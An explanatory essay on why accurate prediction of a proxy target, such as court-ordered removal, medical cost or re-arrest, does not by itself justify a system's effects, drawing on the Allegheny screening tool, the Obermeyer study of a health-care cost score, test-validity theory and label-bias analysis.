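# When predictive accuracy on a proxy target justifies what an AI system does

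## Proxy targets and the argument from accuracy

Many AI systems predict a recorded quantity as a proxy for something their makers care about but cannot record. For example, a court that wants to know whether a defendant is dangerous has records of arrests, and developers who want a chatbot to give helpful answers have judgments from paid raters. People who build or buy such systems often argue that the predictions match the records, so the system works and its effects are justified. This is sometimes a good defence, but when the records are the wrong thing to predict, predicting them more accurately does not help.

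Since August 2016, staff on the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether a call warrants an investigation. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, who developed the score, trained its second version to predict whether a court would order a child's removal from home within two years (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). If a court later removed one child and not another, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 76 per cent of the time. The county's public page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of harm, and reports that an independent review found the tool ethically appropriate, "particularly because it improved accuracy compared to prior approaches". But the model predicts removal, which only partly overlaps with harm, since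 a court can remove a child who was in no danger and a badly treated child can go unnoticed for years.

### From goal to effect

A construct is what a system's makers or users care about but cannot record directly. A proxy target is the recorded variable that a model learns to predict in its place. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write the construct as Y* and the proxy target as Y. Their examples include the cost of care as a proxy for medical need, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's reviews for job performance.

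Somebody makes a choice at each step from the goal to the construct, the proxy target, the prediction, the action and the effect on people. Allegheny County's goal was to protect children. It could have scored every child at birth but chose to score only children about whom somebody had called, which made the construct the risk to a child already suspected of being harmed. The first version of the tool had two targets: removal from home, and a second call about a child whose case the staff had closed without investigation. The developers later dropped the second target, which changed the scores but not the goal. They did so partly because repeated calls can come out of a custody dispute, and partly because calls were the most racially disproportionate step in the process.

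To predict the target, the developers chose 45,801 past referrals and a statistical method that kept 126 of 451 candidate predictors. Under the rule for acting on these predictions, an investigation is the default if the highest score on a call is above 17 out of 20 and a child aged 16 or younger is involved. A supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. Raising the threshold to 19 would send investigators to fewer families without changing any prediction. The effect on a family also depends on what investigators do when they arrive, since the same score can lead to a visit that brings help or one that begins a child's removal.

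Outsiders pay the least attention to the link from construct to target. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) watched a team work on this link during six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and the managers wanted to sell better "leads". The team first defined a good lead as someone a dealer could finance, then as someone a particular dealer would approve. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. People in the business believed that approval became likely above 500, so the team ended up defining a good lead as anyone with a score over 500.

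Each step was reasonable, and nobody on the team explicitly debated its ethics, but the steps changed how applicants would be treated. With dealers' decisions as the target, most applicants would have reached the dealer most likely to accept them. With the 500 line, people below it might have reached no dealer at all. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the first target was fairer, because it would also have copied any prejudices the dealers already had. The company eventually halted the project because the models did little better than a coin flip on people close to the line, not because of doubts about the target.

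Three kinds of system share this chain. A risk score, such as the Allegheny score, estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, and somebody uses it to decide how to treat that person. A preference predictor predicts what a person will choose, click on or rate highly. For example, a video site might predict whether a viewer will finish a clip (the proxy target) because it hopes to show clips the viewer will be glad to have seen (the construct). A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. For example, raters compare two answers to the same question, the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and developers then adjust a chatbot until its answers score highly.

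Risk scores, preference predictors and reward models differ in how their predictions are used. A risk score informs a decision about a person, and an official can often overrule it. A preference predictor selects what someone sees, usually without anyone reviewing the choice. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) give the example of an advertiser who targets ads to maximise engagement, a choice that is optimal by that measure but may still be bad for society. A reward model shapes another model's behaviour, so its mistakes reach people in answers that look like any others.

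### What the accuracy figures measure

Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's predictions match the proxy target on data not used in training. To measure it, developers hold back some records, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the outcomes in the held-back records. In Allegheny, 32,224 records were used for training and 13,577 for testing. The simplest measure, held-out accuracy in the narrow sense, is the share of predictions that are correct. It is misleading when the outcome is rare. If 5 per cent of people have the outcome, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right 95 per cent of the time. Developers therefore often report two other figures.

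Calibration concerns the level of the predictions. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a probability p, a share p go on to have the recorded outcome:

P(Y = 1 | prediction = p) = p.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", concerns their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

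AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ordering. A model can order cases well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged. A model that assigns everyone the average rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. For reward models, the usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the preferred output above the others.

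Each of these figures relates predictions to Y, not to Y*. More test data won't help if the same process produced the labels in the training and test sets. Passi and Barocas point out that the metrics then show how well the model predicts the label, but not when it is wrong about the true outcome. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) give the example that a model can look accurate at predicting re-arrest but be quite inaccurate at predicting offending.

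### The argument and its premises

The argument from accuracy is the inference from accurate prediction of a proxy target to the conclusion that the system's effects are justified. In public it is often very short. When researchers found racial bias in a health-care score sold by UnitedHealth Group, the company replied, as Government Technology reported, that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The maker of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, answered other critics in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* by pointing to an increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70, which it said the score meets. Taken alone, each remark supports one premise. The full argument needs four:

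1. Accuracy premise: the system predicts the proxy target well on held-out data.
2. Target premise: the proxy target represents the construct well enough for the use in question.
3. Use premise: the prediction stays informative once people act on it or a system is trained against it, and acting on it serves the goal.
4. Comparison premise: no available alternative serves the goal as well with less harm, and the harm that remains is worth bearing.
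5. Therefore, the system's effects are justified.

Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold, as some invented cases show. The accuracy premise fails if a water company ranks its pipes by forecast leaks, which are exactly what it cares about, but the ranking does no better than a random order on new pipes. The target premise fails if a school gives extra maths lessons to pupils whom a model correctly predicts will fail a test, but the test is so wordy that the marks mostly reflect reading speed. The use premise fails if a navigation app correctly forecasts which road would otherwise be clear at five o'clock, but congests it by sending every driver down it. The comparison premise fails if a bank's model identifies fraudulent payments and freezing the accounts stops them, but texting customers to ask for confirmation would stop as many without locking anyone out.

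Evidence for the target premise has to come from outside the accuracy figures. Gathering and weighing it is part of the study of construct validity, which asks whether a measurement measures what people take it to measure. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the Allegheny model, conceded that it might be predicting how institutions respond rather than the danger to the child, so they matched its scores to hospital records. The odds of a later visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after any other. They used cancer as a placebo because abuse does not cause it, and across all children its link with the score was too weak to tell from chance. Among non-black children, however, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, with a confidence interval that excludes 1. The hospital data therefore support the target, but they do not show how far the score follows ill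 health or hospital use in general.

Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill make a much fuller version of the argument in their ethical review, which Allegheny County published in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They hold that ethical questions about such tools are "essentially and unavoidably comparative", because somebody will make these decisions with or without a model. They also hold that predictive models are "both more accurate than any alternative" and more transparent. These claims address the accuracy premise and much of the comparison premise. Dare and Gambrill are more careful about the target, accepting that a family's past dealings with the agency may lead the tool to overstate its risk. They reply that a high score triggers an inquiry meant to find out the actual risk and to help if needed.

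This reply is legitimate, because the target premise requires only that the target be good enough for the use in question. A rough target may be good enough for deciding where to look, but it would not be for deciding whom to punish. Dare and Gambrill themselves draw this contrast with police stop-and-search. But the reply then depends on investigations being mild and correcting their own errors, and no AUC can establish that.

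The claim that a model is "more accurate than any alternative" also has a problem. A hotline worker is thinking about whether the child is safe, not about what a judge will order in eighteen months. If the worker flags a child who is being hurt and no court intervenes, a test against Y counts the flag as an error. Comparing people and models on the proxy target therefore favours the model to the extent that the people were trying to judge the construct.

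*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight consequential systems, including the Allegheny score and COMPAS. It argues that decisions based on predictions about individuals should be presumed illegitimate until the developer shows how the system avoids a list of recurring flaws, including a mismatch between target and construct. Even without so strong a presumption, a developer who has shown only the first premise must still show the other three. American discrimination law already places a similar burden of proof on employers who plead business necessity, the defence that a practice with unequal results is job related and needed for the business.

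### Why the argument persuades

Still, accuracy has advantages over other justifications. Outsiders can test it. The health-records company Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version after that study and a series of news reports. Testing also takes little effort, because the outcomes are usually in the database already. And an accuracy claim is hard to reinterpret to suit the person making it. The Allegheny team first reported an AUC of 77 to 78 per cent, then noticed that siblings could fall on both sides of the split between training and test data, which made the model look more accurate than it was, and published the correction. A claim that a tool is "fair" or "supports families" would probably be much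 harder to retract so clearly.

A long record of evidence also supports the argument. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces it to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 scored Illinois parole applicants by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each man had. Of the 68 men with at least 16 factors, one committed another crime; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess's method predicted about as well as two prison psychiatrists, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". The psychologist Paul Meehl collected similar comparisons in a 1954 book, and the results have hardly changed since. In a meta-analysis published in 2000 and covering 136 predictions, mechanical rules were clearly more accurate than clinical judgement in 46 per cent of cases, about as accurate in 48 per cent, and clearly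 less accurate in under 6 per cent.

Recht thinks the result is close to a matter of definition. Take all the people whose records look the same, and let q be the share of them who turn out to have the outcome. A rule that sees only the records must give them all one prediction, p. If the judge scores predictions by squared error, the average penalty for the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The penalty's derivative in p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest at p = q. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, and the natural way to estimate that rate is from a table of past cases, so long as the future resembles the past. Other scoring rules give other formulas, but the best prediction still depends only on q and the rule. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of metric determines which method of prediction scores best.

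The derivation holds for any outcome, including arrests, hospital bills, videos watched to the end, and even coin tosses, where the best forecast is a probability of one half. So although a century of comparisons between formulas and experts is strong evidence that formulas predict recorded outcomes well, it is not evidence that the right outcomes were recorded.

Accuracy is hard to manipulate once the target is fixed, but the developer chooses the target. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. They found that the data scientists set firm cut-offs for predictive performance (one would not proceed with an AUC under 0.7) but treated validity as something they could trade against cost and simplicity. One interviewee, who set out to predict complications of diabetes, first chose a heart condition as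 the target and found it hard to predict. The interviewee then switched to kidney function, which was easier to predict partly because it was closely related to measurements already among the model's inputs. The interviewee was demonstrating a method and said the problem would matter more in a clinic.

Another of the fifteen had a model that predicted test results for coeliac disease with good accuracy, but gave up the project because doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic meant to use the model on every patient.

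## Construct validity: whether the target measures what matters

Psychologists had to validate measurements without a recorded outcome long before anyone trained a model on patient records. A questionnaire can yield an anxiety score, but there is no record of people's true anxiety to compare it with. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence a publisher should gather before releasing a test, and its main innovation was the term construct validity. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained the reasoning behind the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Meehl's 1954 book had compared formulas with clinicians using recorded outcomes, whereas construct validity is for cases that have none.

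Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measurement as a measure of a particular construct. Cronbach and Meehl distinguished it from criterion validity, the degree to which a score predicts or correlates with a separate outcome that people accept as the standard. If an employer tests applicants with blocks to predict their output on the job, and output is what the employer wants, a correlation between scores and output is enough. But if nobody accepts any single outcome as an adequate definition of the quality being tested, one correlation cannot show what the test measures.

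Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations matter. The test might instead pick out students with academic ambitions, who would sweat less at a financial threat. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. That pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable facts. A measure gains support as predictions from this network come true.

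They also doubted that the criterion is always a better measure than the test. Suppose a psychologist checks a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, and the two disagree about one patient. The psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed easy-going but was rated rigid for leaning over to straighten a desk blotter. That rating may be no better a sample of rigidity than the test. In machine learning, the labels in a test set play the same role as the psychiatrist's ratings and deserve the same doubt.

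A measure can turn out to be better than the standard first used to check it. People had reason to trust mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot, and they now trust the thermometer over their sense of touch. A recorded variable can likewise be a better measure than the judgement it replaces, but showing this takes evidence independent of the variable.

Messick later combined the various kinds of validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) into a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support what people infer from scores and do with them. He names two main ways a measure can fail. It can leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or something other than the construct can affect the scores, as reading speed did in the wordy maths test, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance.

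### Kinds of evidence

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this work to machine learning. They treat the choice of a target as a set of assumptions linking something unobservable to recorded data, and list seven aspects of validity for testing them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws on the same framework to examine AI models that grade other models' answers. American rules on hiring tests also sort evidence by type of validity.

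A measure has face validity if its results look plausible. Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly ever changes that fast, so something else must have changed his score. Plausible scores prove little, because checking face validity can reject a measure but cannot establish that it is valid. Coston and colleagues compare the check to a hypothesis test for this reason.

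To check content validity, the developer compares the parts of the construct with the parts of the measure. Income is a poor measure of socioeconomic status because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so it would rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low. Re-arrest, as a measure of reoffending, leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. This check requires a clear account of the construct but no data, so a developer can do it before training a model.

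Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. Such a disagreement shows that something is wrong, but as Cronbach and Meehl point out, the fault could lie in either measure or in the idea of the construct. Agreement can also mislead if both measures share a flaw. For example, two risk scores trained on arrests would probably agree with each other however badly arrests reflected crime.

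A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track things it should not. Psychologists long struggled to show that tests of social intelligence measured anything distinct, because the scores correlated so highly with mental alertness. Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate roughly how much of a test's variance is relevant, which is more useful than just calling the test valid. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in common, so at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60² = 36 per cent is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between 36 and 84 per cent.

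Predictive validity is the kind of validity easiest to confuse with predictive accuracy. A measure has it if its measurements predict other things that should go with the construct and that weren't used to build the measure. Measurements of height, for instance, should partly predict weight. Jacobs and Wallach stress that this differs from prediction on held-out data. If a model forecasts hospital bills, comparing its forecasts with new patients' bills tests its accuracy, while comparing the forecasts with those patients' blood pressure tests whether the bills reflect health. The Allegheny team tested predictive validity in this sense when it compared risk scores with hospital injuries.

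Jacobs and Wallach add hypothesis validity, which some traditions merge with predictive validity. They also add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a measure and is much more contested.

### Cost as a measure of medical need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, scores of this general type cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used, the cost model sold by UnitedHealth Group.

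The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

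The score was well calibrated to cost for both groups. Among patients with scores near the median, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found almost no racial bias, and the small differences would not have suggested that Black patients were ranked too low for their health.

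At equal scores, however, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of health, since people who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier trials and long-term studies that the gap in blood pressure alone implies a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality, and the gap in long-term blood sugar a 30 per cent difference.

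The disparity arose because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The average difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers such as transport, work and child care, as well as patients' trust in doctors and doctors' perceptions of patients. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The study does not estimate how much each cause contributes, but cost understates Black patients' needs whichever matters most.

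The researchers simulated how much this affected access to the programme by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This shows how large the disparity was, but it is not a forecast of what a new score would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the score was supposed to predict, which nobody knows in advance. It also did not bring in sicker white patients from below the threshold.

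In a more practical experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again leaving out race, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the roughly 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

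| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, but none does badly on the others. The Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A developer could defend any of the three models on accuracy, so accuracy doesn't help in choosing among them.

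Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that filled the same number of places at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. The power to overrule a score is therefore weak protection against a bad target, at least when the score also determines which patients the doctors consider.

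The maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced future cost as the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

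### Why a better cost model would not have helped

A simplified example shows why a better forecast of cost could not have achieved this. Suppose that a patient with H chronic conditions costs C = kH, where k is the amount that the health system spends per condition. Let k be $2,000 for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, who get less care for the same illness. A perfect forecast of cost gives everyone a score R equal to C, so

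H = R / k.

At a score of $8,000, white patients have four conditions and Black patients have five. The equation includes neither the size of the training set nor the type of model. More records and better methods bring an imperfect forecast closer to R = C, where this gap appears. Held-out data would not expose the gap either, because the costs in the test set come from the same unequal spending.

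Greater accuracy can make matters worse. In the example, a crude model that used only the number of conditions would give everyone with five conditions the same forecast. If the developer adds past spending, the model can identify patients who get less care, correctly forecast lower costs for them, and move them down the list. Leaving out race does not prevent this, because past spending carries much of the same information. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore conclude that accurate cost prediction "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

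In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, cost lacks content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health, and it lacks predictive validity because patients with equal predicted costs are not equally healthy. They also argue that it lacks discriminant validity, because only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black, fewer than racial disparities in health would lead one to expect. Taken alone, that figure is weak evidence. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample, so an auditor who compared the two percentages might have concluded that the score favoured them. Only a comparison with health reveals the fault, and the industry compared the scores with cost. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten leading algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

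Cost is still a good target for some purposes, such as estimating how much an insurer should set aside for next year's bills. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the programme aimed partly to save money, which made cost a reasonable choice. But such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost therefore seems a better target than total cost, even for saving money.

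### Targets chosen because the data were there

Insurers already hold cost data, and developers elsewhere in medicine also often choose targets because the data are available. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, in *Burying the Lead* (2025), searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 on tools that use the free text of health records to support clinical decisions. Ten met their criteria. For each, they used the clinical goal to work out what the model should predict and where its labels should come from, then compared this with the target the developers had used. In three, the target was invalid for the goal.

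One team wanted a model to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's priority rules, but trained it on past decisions that did not always follow those rules. Relabelling the records would have taken too much time. Another team wanted to match people with lower back pain to the best treatment. Its data recorded where clinicians had referred each patient, but not whether the treatment worked.

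The remaining team wanted to detect depression in cancer patients early because doctors often missed it. But when doctors miss a case, the record shows no depression, so the labels were wrong for exactly the patients the tool was meant to find. A model that predicted the labels perfectly would miss those patients again. The team tried several substitute labels but found none good enough for the final model.

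All three teams acknowledged these problems and carried on, because the data could still serve another purpose, such as speeding up processing or testing whether an extra source of data improved accuracy. These are legitimate research goals, but readers may not notice that the purpose has changed. The abstract of the back-pain paper still describes such models as "suggesting optimal treatments". Ten papers from one area of clinical research cannot show how common invalid targets are, and Kernahan and colleagues, who had only the published descriptions to go on, do not claim that the targets in the other seven are valid. But the cases do show how researchers can keep using a target they themselves doubt. They start with the data set and change the goal to fit it, much as the car-loan team did in Passi and Barocas's study.

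### Whether bad effects count against the measure

Test theorists disagree about whether harmful effects are evidence against a measure or only against a way of using it. Messick includes consequences in validity, but he holds that harm counts against a measure only when it results from a flaw in the measurement, such as construct-irrelevant variance. He treats harm that follows from an accurate description of real differences as a problem of social policy.

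Sick Black patients missed out on extra care because differences in access had lowered their cost scores, so under this condition the harm counts against the score as a measure of need. If a sound measure had selected more Black patients because more of them were seriously ill, the unequal numbers would not have counted against it. Jacobs and Wallach go further than Messick on use. They hold that people should not use measurements in any context where the consequences would compromise values they wish to uphold, whether or not the measurement is at fault.

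*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much narrower definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, validity doesn't depend on how people use the scores.

Taken literally, this definition lets cost count as a valid measure of need. Medical need exists, and sicker patients tend to cost more because they are sicker. Access to care also affected cost, but the definition does not require need to be the only cause. A defender could reply that a valid measure may still be biased and that bias calls for a separate test. That position is coherent, but it makes "valid" too weak to establish the target premise, which requires a target good enough for the use in question. The definition's emphasis on causes is more helpful as a guide to investigation.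 Tracing how an illness becomes a bill, from the first symptom through the appointment and referral to the treatment, would have revealed several points at which equally sick patients could end up with different costs.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), Cizek separates what test scores mean from whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. Good evidence on either question cannot make up for poor evidence on the other. Even if a biology exam covers the syllabus well, schools need separate evidence to justify requiring a pass for graduation, such as evidence that the requirement keeps more pupils in school.

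Cizek allows that the effects of using a measure occasionally expose a fault in it. In one experiment, men packed golf balls more slowly than women because the assembly line was so close that their longer arms got in the way. The men's higher failure rate revealed that arm length was affecting the measure of packing speed. Low enrolment of Black patients could lead to a similar discovery, but data on their health would still be needed to prove the fault.

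If the cost score is meant to forecast cost, it passes Cizek's first question, which is about what scores mean, and the mistake was to use it to rank patients by need. If it is meant to measure need, it fails that question. The company took the first view when it replied that predicting cost was what the model "was designed to do", but Obermeyer and colleagues report that the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Cizek's procedure would have required a choice between the two, because it begins with a written statement of what the scores are supposed to mean and then collects evidence for that claim.

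The choice of definition also affects who has to look for harm. Shepard (2016), who defends including test use in validity, observes that even people who disagree with an official definition have to acknowledge when they depart from it. If the definition left use out, a vendor could truthfully call a score valid and leave the hospital to examine its effects. Cizek still wants those effects studied, but concedes that the methods for doing so are far less developed than those for establishing what scores mean, and suggests borrowing from the evaluation of public programmes.

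It is practical to ask what the scores measure separately from how they should be used. The researchers' evidence about what the scores measured did not depend on who joined the programme, so the maker could have checked whether patients with equal scores were equally ill before any hospital used the scores. But even a sound measure of need would not have settled how to use it. The programme assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, and comparing scores with illness cannot test that assumption.

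## Label bias: how recorded outcomes depart from real ones

Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome of concern. It may be harder to notice when the two look alike. A hospital bill is plainly different from an illness, so a careful buyer might question it as a target. Records of new arrests look closer to what a court concerned about reoffending wants to predict, since an arrest usually does follow an offence. But police miss many offences, and they miss more in some places than in others, so arrest records differ systematically from reoffending.

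Suppose that courts release 1,000 defendants in each of two districts, North and South, and that 20 per cent of each group commit one more offence. An offence leads to an arrest half the time in North and a quarter of the time in South, and police never arrest anyone innocent. The re-arrest rates are then

North: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

South: 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

A perfectly calibrated predictor of re-arrest that uses only a defendant's district gives a risk of 10 per cent in North and 5 per cent in South, even though defendants in the two districts reoffend at the same rate. A court that detained everyone with a predicted risk above 8 per cent would detain every defendant in North and nobody in South. The predictor's AUC is 0.59 for re-arrest but 0.50 for reoffending, which is no better than guessing.

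Undetected offences would do less damage if police missed the same share of offences in both districts. If they detected a quarter in each, every defendant would get the same score of 5 per cent, which would underestimate offending.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment of this sort, the "Oracle Test", from earlier work on the Allegheny tool. The developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy target perfectly and asks which concerns remain. In the example of the two districts, the whole problem would remain. *Designing equitable algorithms* by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) presents calibration as a fairness principle, because a given score then means the same empirical risk in every group, which in this example is the risk of arrest.

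### What makes a record biased

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, state the fault as a condition on causes. Let A be a person's group, Y* the true outcome and Y the record that it produces. The record is unbiased if

P(Y | Y*, A) = P(Y | Y*),

which means that among people with the same true outcome, the group makes no difference to what the record shows. The two districts break the condition, because a reoffender's chance of arrest is 50 per cent in North and 25 per cent in South.

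Some proxies come before the true outcome rather than result from it. A health agency might use smoking as a proxy for later lung disease. The condition is then reversed, so that among people with the same proxy value, the true outcome must not depend on group. Smoking would fail this condition if one group also breathed dirtier air, because that group would have more lung disease at the same level of smoking.

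This account helps decide whether a model should use race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give a case in favour. If a model of diabetes risk leaves out race and ethnicity, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients miss a screening they could expect to benefit from. Adding race corrects a real error if the data record diabetes equally well in each group.

The same correction can backfire when the record is biased. Mhasawade and colleagues tested it on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team used, treating chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of health. A model of medical cost that left out race underestimated white patients' costs relative to Black patients'. Adding race evened out the costs at the score where doctors begin to consider patients for extra care, so an auditor who looked only at cost would have recorded an improvement in fairness. But adding race also widened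 the gap in chronic conditions.

### When more information makes a score worse

When the label is biased, adding a feature to a risk score can raise its accuracy on the proxy target and lower it on the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. This is a risk for the many designers who give the model every feature they have, on the theory that training will ignore the useless ones.

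Suppose two defendants have three past arrests each, one in North and one in South. Three arrests suggest about six offences in North, where police catch half, and about twelve in South, where they catch a quarter. Past behaviour is an imperfect guide, so suppose also that each defendant's number of offences over the next few years falls halfway between their past number and an average of four. The defendant in North then commits five offences and can expect 2.5 arrests, while the defendant in South commits eight and can expect two. Taking the district into account correctly raises the forecast of arrests for the defendant in North, even though that defendant commits fewer offences.

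The formal condition compares the feature's relation to each outcome. Let Z be the feature in question and X all the other features. Suppose also that the model's prediction is linear in Z. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving Z out does at least as well on the true outcome, measured by squared error, if

Cov(Y*, Z | X) and Cov(Y, Z | X) have opposite signs.

The reason is visible in a rearrangement of their proof. Write F for the best prediction of the proxy target with Z and S for the best prediction without it. The difference between their errors on the true outcome is

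E[(F − Y*)²] − E[(S − Y*)²] = E[Var(F | X)] − 2E[Cov(F, Y* | X)].

Adding Z makes predictions vary among people who are otherwise alike, and this variation increases the error unless it goes in the right direction often enough. If Z moves predictions in the wrong direction, the covariance is negative and both terms increase the fuller model's error. Adding Z can also increase the error when the covariance isn't negative. In the original two-district example, district is unrelated to offending, so the covariance is zero, but including district still increases the error.

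Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more information still helps if the record differs from the truth only by independent noise, so none of this is an argument for small models in general.

They then turned to 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests. Another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The re-arrests were real, but nobody had a record of actual offending, so the researchers simulated it. They assumed that the probability of a new offence was

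logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where Z marks a heavily policed district and ρ sets how location relates to offending among people of the same age and record. When ρ was negative, the model without location had the higher AUC for offending. When ρ was sufficiently positive, the model with location did better.

Whether dropping location would improve a real risk score therefore depends on ρ, which no number of arrest records can reveal. The medical evidence is firmer because the hospital data include a measure of health. A cost model with 128 predictors, all about current health, found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions than a model with 150 predictors that added past costs and demographic details. The smaller model did so at every programme size the researchers tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

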